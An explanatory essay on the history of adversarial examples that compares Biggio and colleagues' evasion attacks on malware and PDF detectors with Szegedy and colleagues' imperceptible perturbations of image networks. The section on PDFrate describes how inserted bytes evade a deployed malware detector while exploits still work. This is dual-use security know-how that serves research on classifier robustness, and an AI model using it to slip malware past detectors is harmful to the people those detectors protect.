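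A score can be flat where an attack starts and still be easy to change. Suppose a network's score is 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), where h = 20 − 4n and n is the number of times the attacker has added some harmless keyword. The network flags files that score 0.5 or more. Before any additions, the score is 0.999999998. The first addition lowers it by only about 0.0000001, so an attack that stops when a step lowers the score by less than 0.000001 would stop immediately. Yet six additions lower h to −4 and the score to about 0.018, far below the threshold.

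The gradient at an input does not measure how far away the boundary is. In the example, an attacker can avoid this problem by following h instead of the final score, because h drops by 4 with every addition. In a real network, the hidden units may also be saturated, which makes h flat. The attacker then needs some other guide, such as the location of known benign files.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, proposed a simple test for this kind of failure, which is to rerun the attack with no limit on how much it may change the input. Inputs from every class are then within reach, so a successful attack exists, and if the search still fails, the search is at fault. They recommended changing the function that the attack minimises, as the mimicry term had done earlier, but warned that finding a good replacement is hard and not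 easy to automate.

Researchers have repeated the mistake of taking a failed attack to mean that a model is safe many times since 2013. In one case from Biggio's keynote, a published defence had 94% accuracy under the original attack but 0% after researchers corrected the attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes gradient masking, where the local gradient does not point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples, as one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective until someone breaks it.

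### When does descent fail on an RBF machine?

Biggio and colleagues had seen plain gradient descent get stuck on some support vector machines with RBF kernels, as well as on neural networks. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured how often this happened at different values of the kernel parameter γ. They limited each attack to 30 steps because longer attacks changed the inputs so much that a person checking them would easily notice the changes.

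One test measured how often an attack could make an SVM mistake handwritten ones for twos. The success rate was 100% at γ = 0.05, 90.1% at γ = 0.1, 36.3% at γ = 0.125, and 1.5% at γ = 0.5. The SVM's accuracy on unaltered digits stayed between 98.6% and 99.8% throughout. Making it mistake twos for ones was harder, and succeeded only 17% of the time at γ = 0.05. Attacks on linear SVMs succeeded every time.

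When γ is large, each training example influences only nearby points, so the gap between two classes can become a flat region where gradient descent stalls or moves away from the boundary.

Han and Rubinstein concluded that a careful choice of γ could make an SVM much more robust to gradient descent without loss of accuracy. But another of their experiments shows that this protection is narrow. They trained SVMs to recognise all ten digits by scoring each digit and choosing the one with the highest score. At γ = 0.5, plain gradient descent fooled two such classifiers about 24% of the time.

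They then changed what the attack minimised. Plain descent lowers the leading score, f₁, but it may lower the runner-up, f₂, at the same time, so that the order never changes. The new attack lowers the ratio f₁/f₂ instead. The gradient of this ratio is:

∇(f₁/f₂) = (f₁/f₂)(∇f₁/f₁ − ∇f₂/f₂)

The bracket compares how fast the two scores change in proportion to their size, so the attack can search for changes that lower the highest score by a larger proportion than the second-highest, even when both are tiny. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against the same two classifiers and three others with the same settings. The average change to an image was about 18 in l1 distance, roughly the same as in the cases where plain descent had succeeded.

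The ratio attack works best when both scores are positive. On USPS, a set of digits scanned from envelopes, the runner-up's score was always negative, and success rose only from 38.2% to 71.2%. The method cannot be used against a detector that sorts files into malicious and benign, because with two classes one score is the negative of the other and the ratio never changes.

### An attack on a working detector

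The 2013 PDF study used small training sets and surrogates of the same type as their targets. A year later, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files uploaded by users. The model they chose was trained on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files, ten times as many files as in the whole 2013 study. It was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that voted "malicious".

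PDFrate used 202 features, such as the number of fonts, the length of the author's name and the size of the file. Its designers had publicly described 135 of them. Šrndić and Laskov found a safe way to alter 68, including 33 that they could only increase.

Šrndić and Laskov's method exploited a difference between PDFrate and ordinary PDF readers. A PDF reader starts at the end of the file and follows a table to the objects it needs, whereas PDFrate searched the raw bytes from beginning to end. PDF readers therefore ignored text inserted between the table and the end of the file, but this text changed PDFrate's counts. The researchers submitted every altered malicious file to Wepawet, another analysis service, and confirmed that the exploits still worked.

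Turning the attack's output into a file was still awkward, because many features depend on one another. For one file, the gradient attack produced a size of −426,760 and a PDF version of −4. Šrndić and Laskov ignored impossible values like these, made the other changes one feature at a time, and accepted a file that was reasonably close to the attack's output.

They started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training collection. Before the attack, all but three scored 100%. They ran the 2013 attack, including its mimicry term, against a surrogate RBF SVM and sent the resulting files to PDFrate. For comparison, they also copied as many features as possible from a benign file into each malicious one. They tried 30 benign files for each malicious file and kept the version that best evaded a classifier of their own.

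An attacker who knew only the features, and trained on other files, lowered PDFrate's median score to 34% with the gradient attack and 42% with copying. When the attacker also had PDFrate's training files, the gradient attack lowered the score to 29%. Copying lowered it to 28% when the attacker had the training files and also knew the type of classifier. If PDFrate had flagged only files scoring above 50%, at least three-quarters of the altered files would have passed in every case except when the attacker used copying and knew only the features.

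The surrogate behind the 34% figure classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, and it misclassified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as benign before they were altered. The attack still transferred, which is stronger evidence for transfer than the 2013 surrogate test, where the data matched closely and the type of classifier was the same. Yet the copying result suggests that knowing the features mattered more than having a gradient.

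Šrndić and Laskov also tested a proposal from PDFrate's designers to defend the system by including some expected attack files in its training data. Biggio and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2013. The defence worked well against the expected attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against a different one.

PDFrate was a single research system whose model did not seem to change over time, and Šrndić and Laskov did not expect their exact figures to carry over to other detectors. They also admitted that anyone who knew to look for the inserted text could easily detect it. In their view, the general weakness was hand-picked features. Designers choose side effects of malware that are easy to compute, and an attacker can change many of these without touching the malicious code.

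The same criticism applies to the 2013 keyword counts. The digit classifier worked directly on pixels, but it was linear. None of these experiments tested a deep network that learned its own features from raw images.

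## How did deep-learning researchers come upon the same effect?

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found the effect by accident. He used a network's gradient to alter an image and expected the picture to change visibly, but the network's answer changed while the picture looked the same. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* as one of two odd properties of deep networks. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer, and on photographs that change was too small to see.

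### A detector that did not work

Drago Anguelov, who led Szegedy's small team at Google, told the story in the *Drago Anguelov* episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent. The team had networks that could classify a picture, and it wanted a detector, which also finds where the object is. The idea was to take a network that recognised a cat and carry the signal backwards through its layers to the pixels. The pixels that had produced the answer "cat" would then show where the cat was. Anguelov credits the idea to their director, Hartmut Neven, and thinks some of it came from Szegedy.

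Szegedy tried this and reported that it did not work. The image looked the same, but the network now classified the cat as something else, such as a giraffe. Anguelov recalls that Szegedy spent perhaps two months debugging, partly because Google's training software was hard to debug, and also tried the procedure on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who was then at the University of Montreal, gives a slightly different account. According to *What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020), notes on a lecture Goodfellow gave at Stanford, Szegedy wanted to understand how his network worked. He took a picture of one object and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the score of another class, hoping to turn the picture into the other object. The picture barely changed to a human eye, which looked like a bug. *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow,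 2016), the slides of an earlier lecture, includes a demonstration headed "Turning Objects into 'Airplanes'".

The two accounts describe nearly the same procedure and the same surprise, but they differ on Szegedy's purpose. The 2013 paper lends some support to Anguelov's version, because Szegedy and colleagues mention in it that one can locate an object using a classifier that was not trained on object locations.

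Szegedy and Anguelov disagree about the date. In an interview with Alexandr Wang, published by Wang's company Scale AI, Szegedy said that he discovered the examples in 2011 and set them aside for "more than a year, or almost two years". Anguelov puts the discovery at "2013 or so", which would leave no time for so long a wait. Both men were speaking from memory, years afterwards. If Szegedy's date is right, he cannot have made the first examples with AlexNet, the network behind the paper's best-known pictures, because AlexNet did not appear until 2012.

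Szegedy blames the delay in publishing on laziness. He and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks" a year earlier, but he did not write it. Then Wojciech Zaremba suggested combining the examples with other people's findings in a joint paper on various intriguing properties. Several people withdrew because they thought their results were not interesting enough, and the paper ended up mostly about adversarial examples. The section that introduces them has the title planned for the earlier paper.

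### Do single units carry meaning?

The other property concerns the units inside a network. To find out what a unit had learned, researchers looked for the images that activated it most strongly. If a unit responded most to pictures of white flowers, they concluded that it detected white flowers. This method assumes that single units are the right place to look for meaning.

Szegedy and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing units with random combinations of units. In a layer with three units, for example, each image produces three activations. Looking at the second unit alone means ranking images by the second activation. Images can also be ranked by a random mixture, such as 0.6 times the first activation, minus 0.3 times the second, plus 0.7 times the third. If each unit stood for one concept, the images ranked highest by a random mixture should have little in common.

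They ranked held-out images in both ways, first with a network trained on MNIST and then with AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The top images for single units in AlexNet shared themes such as white flowers or round, spiky flowers. The top images for random mixtures of units also shared themes, such as white dogs or dogs with brown heads. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations, and that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of them.

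The evidence for this is weak. Szegedy and colleagues judged the groups of pictures by eye and printed only a handful. They did not report how often a random mixture or a single unit produced a recognisable theme, and people are good at finding a theme in any eight or so pictures. The comparison still casts doubt on the older method, because researchers had used the same loose standard to conclude that single units were meaningful.

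Another limit of ranking held-out images is that it shows how a network responds to ordinary pictures but not to the many other inputs close to them. This limit leads to the rest of the paper.

### Why nobody expected it

Szegedy and colleagues explain their surprise by describing how deep networks were thought to generalise. Supporters had argued that many layers let a network recognise an object from a new viewpoint, even though the new picture differs from every training picture at almost every pixel. They took it for granted that a network able to do this could also handle the easier case of a picture almost identical to one it already classified correctly.

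Szegedy and colleagues' main finding was that deep networks violate a smoothness assumption, one they note many kernel methods rely on. The assumption is that around each training image x there is some small distance ε such that the network gives the correct class a high probability for every x + r with ‖r‖ < ε. This is reasonable for vision, since a change too small to see does not turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a bird.

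Goodfellow said in a Stanford lecture that the timing also mattered, because before about 2013 nobody was surprised when a computer misclassified a picture. By then, networks were approaching human accuracy on some tasks, so a mistake that no person would make needed explaining.

### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues write f(x) for the label that the network gives to image x. They choose a wrong label l and look for the smallest change r that produces it:

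minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here m is the number of pixel values. The first condition requires the network to give the altered image the chosen label. The second keeps every pixel between black (0) and white (1), so that the result is still a valid image. This is a minimum-distance attack using the l2 distance.

The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward for a search because a label either changes or does not. A label gives no hint that a small step has helped. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss, the penalty used in training, which is large when the network gives label l a low probability and falls smoothly as that probability rises. The problem becomes:

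minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The number c determines how heavily changes to the image count against a solution. If c is high, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged. If c is low, the search will change the image a lot to make the network more confident in the wrong label.

Suppose a classifier labels a single pixel "bright" when its value is above 0.5, with loss log(1 + exp(−10(x − 0.5))) for that label, and the pixel starts at 0.3. The smallest change that alters the label is just over 0.2. The best change r minimizes c|r| plus the loss. With c = 1 it is 0.42, about twice what is needed. With c = 4 it is 0.24, and it approaches 0.2 as c rises toward 5. Above 5 the change is too small to alter the label, and above about 8.8 it is zero.

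The search should therefore find the largest c that still produces the wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they looked for the minimum c, which would give the largest change in this example. This is presumably a mistake in the description, since the changes they reported are very small. They found c by a line search, solving the problem repeatedly with different values of c to narrow down the best one.

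For each c, they solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. L-BFGS also uses how the slope changed over its last few steps to estimate how the function curves and how far to move next. The "box" is the requirement that each pixel stay between 0 and 1.

For a convex loss, which has a single valley, this procedure would find the smallest change exactly. With a neural network, it can get stuck in a local minimum. The sizes that Szegedy and colleagues report are therefore upper limits on the smallest change needed for each image.

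### Photographs that became ostriches

In the paper's best-known pictures, AlexNet correctly classifies photographs of various subjects, including a school bus. It labels the altered version of each one "ostrich, *Struthio camelus*". The altered versions look the same as the originals, and Szegedy and colleagues had to magnify the differences tenfold to display them.

They measured distortion as the root mean square of the changes to the pixels. The average over 64 examples was 0.0065, equivalent to less than 2 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values in an ordinary digital image. They said they had chosen the printed examples at random, with no selection afterwards.

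Szegedy and colleagues also tried a very different network, which they called QuocNet. It had about a billion parameters and had learned from roughly 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a simple car classifier on the output of its last layer, then altered pictures of cars until the classifier no longer recognised them. The changes were again hard to see.

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that, for every network they studied, they always managed to find an adversarial example close to each image they tried. They gave full error rates only for the digits. For the photographs, they offered only this statement and a few dozen pictures.

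### Six digit classifiers

The digit experiments used small models, none of them convolutional like AlexNet, which classifies photographs. Three were linear softmax classifiers with no hidden layers, which compute one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and turn the ten sums into probabilities. They differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two more were networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units. The last was a softmax classifier that used 400 features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input.

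Szegedy and colleagues altered the training images until each model misclassified all of them, and recorded the average distortion this took.

| Model | Error on test digits | Average distortion for 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
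| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 features | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The first linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the two networks, so hidden layers are not needed for the effect. Heavier weight decay made the linear models harder to fool but also less accurate. With a weight decay of 1, fooling the classifier required more than twice as much distortion, but it misclassified one in five unaltered digits.

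The changes to the digits are roughly ten times as large as those to the photographs. A distortion of 0.06 is about 16 of 255 grey levels, which is visible as speckling against a digit's plain background, although a person can still read the digit easily. The claim that the changes are imperceptible is therefore much more accurate for the photographs.

### Random noise as a control

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether random changes of similar size would also cause errors. They added Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the changes found by search for four of the six models, caused no errors in the two sigmoid networks on the training digits. At 0.3, those networks misclassified only 5% and 4.3% of the digits.

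They also showed digits with added noise whose standard deviation was 1, equal to the range from black to white. The classifier got 51% of these right, even though a person can hardly read them. It got all the adversarial digits wrong, although a person can read those easily.

The linear case shows why direction matters so much. If a change has an average size of σ per pixel, measured as above, and each of an image's n pixels moves in proportion to its weight, the small effects add up and the score changes by σ√n‖w‖. If the pixels move at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only about σ‖w‖. For a digit with 784 pixels, noise would therefore have to be about √784, or 28, times as strong to have the same typical effect. The ratio is larger for a photograph, which has more pixels.

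### Do other models make the same mistakes?

Szegedy and colleagues expected the exact changes that fool a network to depend on chance details of its training, such as its random starting weights. In that case, an image altered to fool one network should not fool another. They tested this by giving each model the digits they had altered to fool the others.

The clearest result came from the linear classifier with a weight decay of 0.01. Digits altered to fool it, with an average distortion of 0.1, also fooled the network with 100-unit layers 35.9% of the time and the one with 200-unit layers 27.3% of the time. Random noise of the same size never fooled either network.

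Other pairs of models shared far fewer mistakes. Digits altered to fool the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network 6.6% of the time and the autoencoder model 2% of the time. The linear model with the heaviest weight decay misclassified 21.1% of them, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training digits, so its error rate is not evidence of transfer.

These models had all learned from the same 60,000 images, so they might have picked up the same quirks from the data. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the training set into two halves. They used the first half to train network A, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and network B, with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. They used the second half to train network C, which had the same design as A. Each network misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test digits.

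For each network, they made the smallest changes they could find to the test digits that would fool it. They then repeated the test with the same changes enlarged by about two-thirds, to an average distortion of 0.1. Each cell in the table lists the error rate for the smallest changes, then the rate for the enlarged ones.

| Digits altered to fool | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
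| A | 100%, 100% | 26.2%, 98% | 5.9%, 43% |
| B | 6.25%, 96% | 100%, 100% | 5.1%, 22% |
| C | 8.2%, 27% | 8.2%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| None (random noise of similar size) | 2.2%, 2.6% | 2.6%, 2.8% | 2.4%, 2.7% |

Network C, trained on the other half of the data, misclassified only 5.9% of the digits that had been altered just enough to fool network A. A minimum-distance attack stops as soon as an image crosses the boundary of the network it was made for, so the image fails against a network whose boundary lies slightly further out. Enlarging the changes raised C's error rate to 43%, while noise of the same size produced an error rate of only 2.7%. The two networks had no training images in common, so they must have learned similar weaknesses from the general character of the data.

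The test was a favourable case for transfer, however, because both halves came from the same collection of digits and all three networks were of the same general type. Szegedy and colleagues reported no figures for transfer between networks that classify photographs.

### Pockets, or straight lines?

If adversarial examples lie close to every image, it is puzzling that networks do so well on test images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, with one near almost every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. Random sampling would hardly ever land in a pocket, but an optimiser could find one. They said they did not know how common the pockets were.

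The way researchers measure accuracy helps explain how a network can score well on a test and still be fooled. They usually assume that test images come independently from the same source as the training images, as Goodfellow (2018) explained in a keynote on defences. An image found by searching for mistakes breaks that assumption, so a good test score doesn't show that the network will classify such an image correctly.

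The paper's results for linear classifiers were already evidence against the pocket explanation, because a linear softmax classifier was about as easy to fool as the networks even though it cannot contain scattered pockets. Its boundaries are flat, and the region it assigns to each digit has no holes or islands.

In December 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the cause was linearity. Modern networks consist largely of units that behave linearly over wide ranges, which makes them easy to train. This linearity also lets many tiny changes add up across the pixels, as in the calculation above for a linear score. It fits the transfer results better than overfitting does, because if each network had overfit its own training set, different networks should make different mistakes.

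In the 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit, called a Lipschitz bound, on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a small change. The limits were above 1 from the first layer onwards, which allows a small change to grow through the network but does not prove that it will. They then added a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples to the training data of a small digit-recognition network. This cut its test error from 1.6% to below 1.2%, but only when they altered the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the images. They did not report whether the retrained network was harder to fool.

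### Publication and review

Szegedy and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv on 21 December 2013, about three months after the security group's paper on evasion. They revised it three times over the next two months. In April 2014 they presented it in Banff, Canada, at the second International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which focused on deep learning and related methods. In 2024 ICLR named it runner-up for its Test of Time award.

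ICLR posted its reviews online that year, and anyone could add a comment. Readers of other submissions used the comments to point out earlier work that their authors had missed. Szegedy and colleagues revised their paper twice in February, in the same weeks as many of those reviews and replies. The final version cites none of the research on evading spam filters and malware detectors, whether or not anyone told them about it.

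## Are the two discoveries the same attack?

The two attacks solve versions of the same problem. Both search for an altered input that stays close to the original but that the classifier mislabels. Biggio and colleagues limit how much the input may change and minimize the classifier's score within that limit, while Szegedy and colleagues choose a wrong label and look for the smallest change that produces it.

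| | Maximum confidence (Biggio) | Minimum distance (Szegedy) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | the score, g(x) | the size of the change, ‖r‖₂ |
| Subject to | d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max | f(x + r) = l |
| Distance used on digits | l1 | l2 |
| Search method | gradient descent | box-constrained L-BFGS |

The last row matters least, because Biggio and colleagues listed L-BFGS among the methods that would work for their problem but chose gradient descent.

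### A linear example

A linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 gives the input (3, 1) a score of 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so it labels the input malicious. The weight vector has length 5, so moving one unit directly against it lowers the score by 5. The nearest point on the boundary is therefore 8/5 = 1.6 away, at (2.04, −0.28), and a minimum-distance attack stops just beyond it. A maximum-confidence attack with a budget of 2.5 continues along the same line to (1.5, −1), where the score is −4.5.

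On a linear model, then, the attacks move in the same direction and differ only in where they stop, provided they measure distance in the same way. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the best step for each measure. In l2, every feature changes in proportion to its weight, while in l1 only the feature with the largest weight changes. In the example, the smallest l1 attack lowers the second feature by 2, ending at (3, −1), whereas the nearest point in l2 is 2.24 away in l1.

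The choice of measure can also affect which models an attack fools. Demontis and colleagues found that l2 attacks on images of digits fooled random forests with small changes. One tree checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and an attack that alters almost every pixel can easily change the result of that check. Against Android malware detectors they used l1 attacks, which alter few features, and the forests were much harder to fool. This was not a controlled comparison, because the data differed as well as the measure.

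### How are the two problems connected?

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) describe both kinds of attack as ways to balance two goals, making the model confidently wrong and keeping the change to the input small. Getting more of one usually means giving up some of the other.

The search that Szegedy and colleagues ran connects the two attacks even more closely. They minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), which combines the aims of a small change and a low loss. If a change r solves this exactly, no change of the same size or smaller can have a lower loss, because its total would then be lower too. So r is also a maximum-confidence attack, with its own size as the budget and the loss in place of the score. Szegedy and colleagues then adjusted c until the label only just changed.

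Exact solutions to the two problems also give the same set of inputs that can evade a classifier within a given budget. If the smallest change that alters an input's label has size 1.6, a maximum-confidence attack succeeds with any budget above 1.6 and fails with any budget below it.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues used this in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) to build a minimum-distance attack out of maximum-confidence steps. Each round takes one step to lower the score within the current budget, then shrinks the budget if the input fools the model and increases it if not. Until the attack first succeeds, it estimates the budget it needs by dividing the score by the size of the gradient. In the linear example, the first estimate is 8/5 = 1.6, which is exact. On a neural network the estimate is approximate, so the budget moves above and below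 the distance to the boundary in smaller and smaller steps.

The two formulations are easy to mix up. The timeline in Biggio's keynote correctly labels the attack by Szegedy and colleagues as minimum-distance, but a later slide writes it as a search within a fixed budget.

### Where do the attacks part company?

When the boundary is curved, the shortest way across it may not lead to the most confident mistake. For example, an input might be able to move only left or right. To the left, its score falls below zero after a distance of 1, dips to −0.1, and rises again. To the right, the score stays positive until a distance of 2 but reaches −5 at a distance of 3. A minimum-distance attack moves the input left. A maximum-confidence attack also moves it left with a budget of 1.5, but moves it right with a budget of 3. On a linear model, a larger budget only moves the input further along the same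 line.

A maximum-confidence attack may also use less than its full budget. In the earlier example of an RBF machine with a malicious training point at (0, 0) and a legitimate one at (2, 0), the score is lowest just past the legitimate point. An attacker who starts at (0.5, 0) gets there after moving about 1.53, and going further raises the score again. These are the exact answers, which a real search may not find.

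Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, found that allowing an attack to make larger changes can expose a different weakness. They attacked the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot. A deep network turns each camera image into 4,096 features, and a separate classifier uses these to name the object. As a defence, they made the classifier reject any input whose features were far from all the training data. This worked against small changes. Larger changes moved an image's features in among those of another class, where no adjustment to the final classifier could separate them, although the image still looked nothing like the other object. An attack on the undefended classifier that stopped at the first wrong label might never have moved the features far enough to reveal this weakness.

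### Which attack makes the better test?

Biggio's group has answered this question both ways. In 2017, Biggio and Roli called it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argued that a real attacker would use the whole perturbation budget, and that minimum-distance examples give guarantees only against an average amount of change. In 2021, Pintor and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, wrote that minimum-distance attacks are better suited to evaluating robustness because one run shows how a classifier performs at every budget. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024), which Biggio and Roli also co-wrote, makes the same argument.

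The 2017 objection applies more to averaging the attack's results than to the attack itself. Suppose the smallest changes that make four inputs evade the classifier are 1, 1, 2 and 8. Their average is 3, which doesn't show that three of the four inputs evade the classifier when changes of up to 2 are allowed. With the four separate numbers, one can calculate the success rate for any limit on the size of the change.

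Minimum-distance attacks are efficient for measuring a model that the tester can inspect. They poorly represent an attacker who must work from a surrogate model or expects the defender to move the threshold, because such an attacker needs a margin of safety.

### Did one attack change the digits more?

Both groups altered MNIST digits, so we can roughly compare the sizes of their changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Biggio and colleagues allowed a total change of 5000/255, or about 19.6, which averages 0.025 for each of the 784 pixels.

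Szegedy and colleagues reported root-mean-square changes, which depend on how the total change is spread across pixels. If every pixel changes equally, the security group's budget gives a root mean square of 0.025. If the whole budget is used to turn about 20 pixels from black to white, it gives 0.158. Szegedy and colleagues' reported averages for their six digit classifiers, 0.058 to 0.14, lie between these limits.

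The figures measure slightly different things. The security budget is a cap on the change to one image, and the SVM classified that image as a seven before the change reached the cap. The other figures are averages, over a whole training set, of the smallest change found for each image. The classifiers also differed, since the SVM had to separate only threes from sevens and the others had to recognise all ten digits. Still, the numbers are no evidence that the security attack altered digits much more heavily.

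They also don't show which changes were easier to see. Twenty pixels flipped from black to white stand out as specks, while a change of 6 grey levels in every pixel is hard to notice. Biggio and Roli write that l1 attacks on images produce a salt-and-pepper effect and l2 attacks produce a slight blur. The two groups' digit experiments therefore differed in how visible the changes were, as well as in where the attacks stopped.

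The invisible changes to photographs had a root mean square of 0.0065, about a tenth of the usual figure for digits, but a photograph has far more pixels. If Szegedy and colleagues averaged over AlexNet's standard input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the total l2 change would be about 2.5. The same calculation gives 1.6 to 3.9 for the digits. The total change was then about the same size in both, but in the photographs it was spread over nearly 200 times as many values.

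Demontis and colleagues give a related explanation. Models with many inputs and weakly constrained weights tend to have large gradients, so tiny changes are enough to cause a misclassification, while simpler models with fewer inputs need changes that a person can see. If this is right, whether the changes are visible depends more on the network and the size of the image than on which of the two attacks is used.

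### Do the transfer tests agree?

Both groups took inputs made to fool one model and tested them on another trained on different data. In the security test, the surrogate was the same type of classifier as the target and was trained on labels the target had assigned. Szegedy and colleagues' setting was less favourable to transfer in that they trained their networks independently on the true labels and, in some tests, used two models with different designs.

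Their attack also stopped sooner, which makes transfer to another classifier less likely. Suppose the real classifier in the linear example has b = −4.5, while the attacker's surrogate has b = −5. The surrogate's nearest boundary point, (2.04, −0.28), scores 0.5 on the real classifier, which still labels it malicious. The maximum-confidence point, (1.5, −1), scores −4 and evades detection.

This makes the two sets of results hard to compare directly. The security group's attacks on SVMs worked almost as well with a surrogate model as with perfect knowledge of the target. When Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on different halves of the data, few of the altered digits that fooled one network also fooled the other. More did so after they enlarged the changes, which in effect moved the attack from minimum distance towards maximum confidence.

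Carlini and Wagner (2016) later varied the confidence directly in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, requiring the wrong class to win on the surrogate by a set margin. As they raised the margin from 0 to 20, the share of examples that transferred rose steadily to nearly 100%.

Confidence on the surrogate helps only if the two models' gradients point in similar directions. Demontis and colleagues showed that, for small l2 changes, the effect of a transferred attack is the best possible effect multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradients. If the real classifier has weights (4, 3) and the surrogate has (3, 4), the cosine is 0.96. An l2 change of size 2.5 chosen using the surrogate then lowers the real score by 12, while an attacker who knows the real weights can lower it by 12.5.

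Demontis and colleagues also combined features of both 2013 designs in one test. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 eights and nines, used the true labels, and mixed linear models, RBF machines, neural networks and random forests. Maximum-confidence attacks transferred between many surrogate-target pairs. Simpler surrogates produced attacks that transferred better on average, and cutting the surrogate's training data to a fifth made little difference.

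### Classes, constraints and layers

The security group's detectors had two classes, while AlexNet had 1,000. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, but with more, the attacker must choose whether to aim for a particular wrong label or accept any of them. Melis and colleagues extended the 2013 security attack to many classes by replacing g with the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and left the rest of the method unchanged.

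The same formula can also express the rules about permitted changes, since each feature can have its own lower and upper limit. For a pixel in a photograph, the limits are black and white. For a keyword count in a PDF file, the lower limit is the original count, so the attacker can only add keywords. Such limits can determine whether an attack is possible. In the linear example, both weights are positive, so an attacker who can only increase features can never lower the score, even though the boundary is only 1.6 away.

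An attacker who alters raw pixels also doesn't have to build a working file from the altered features. This is more a difference between the two applications than between the two groups, because Biggio and colleagues used raw pixels in their digit test.

The neural networks in the security study had one hidden layer, compared with two in the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues and eight layers in total in AlexNet. The chain rule gives the gradient in every case, and the choice of function to minimise may matter more than depth. The security attack lowered the score g, whose slope almost vanishes for a file scored as almost certainly malicious. The usual training loss for the label "legitimate" is −log(1 − g). Its slope with respect to the network's final weighted sum is g, so a search that lowers this loss still has a strong signal when g is close to 1. This may partly explain why plain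 descent stalled on most PDF files while Szegedy and colleagues reported success on every image. However, saturated hidden units can flatten either slope, and the two studies used very different data.

### Blind spots and retraining

Both groups wrote of "blind spots" and connected them with regions of low probability, but they seem to have meant different regions. Biggio and colleagues had in mind blind spots that could be far from any real file, while Szegedy and colleagues found theirs very close to ordinary images. In the robot study, Melis and colleagues found that images can be close together as pixels but far apart in the features a deep network computes from them, which suggests how the two views might fit together.

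Both groups also proposed adding attack samples to the training data. Biggio and colleagues didn't test the idea, and warned that better security would probably mean more false alarms. Szegedy and colleagues tried it on a small digit-recognition network to improve its accuracy on ordinary images.

Each group also suggested a training penalty. Biggio and colleagues wanted to penalise blind spots so that the boundary would close tightly around legitimate samples and force attackers to imitate them. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to penalise the limit on how much each layer can magnify a change. A low enough limit would defeat both attacks. If a model can magnify changes by at most L, no change smaller than 8/L can bring a score of 8 down to zero. In the linear example, L is 5, so 8/L is again 1.6. The limits that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet's eight layers multiply to almost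 800,000, which makes the guarantee too weak to be of practical use for that network.

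## Why did the two groups describe it so differently?

Biggio and colleagues wrote about an attacker getting past a detector, whereas Szegedy and colleagues wrote about a flaw in what deep networks learn. Their descriptions differed mostly because they began with different questions. They also had different expectations, worked mainly with different data and cited different research, though there was some overlap between them.

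### Two abstracts

Biggio and colleagues begin their abstract with "security-sensitive applications" and an adversary who tries to evade a system already in use. They simulate attacks at different "risk levels" by giving the adversary more knowledge of the classifier and more freedom to alter samples. This lets a designer see how a classifier performs under attack and choose a model or its settings accordingly. The abstract ends with malicious PDF files and possible countermeasures.

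In their abstract, Szegedy and colleagues report two "counter-intuitive properties" of deep networks, the second being that the mapping from input to output is "fairly discontinuous". The words "attack", "adversary" and "security" do not occur in their paper. They use "adversarial examples" only as a name for the altered images, and in the closing discussion they switch to "adversarial negatives".

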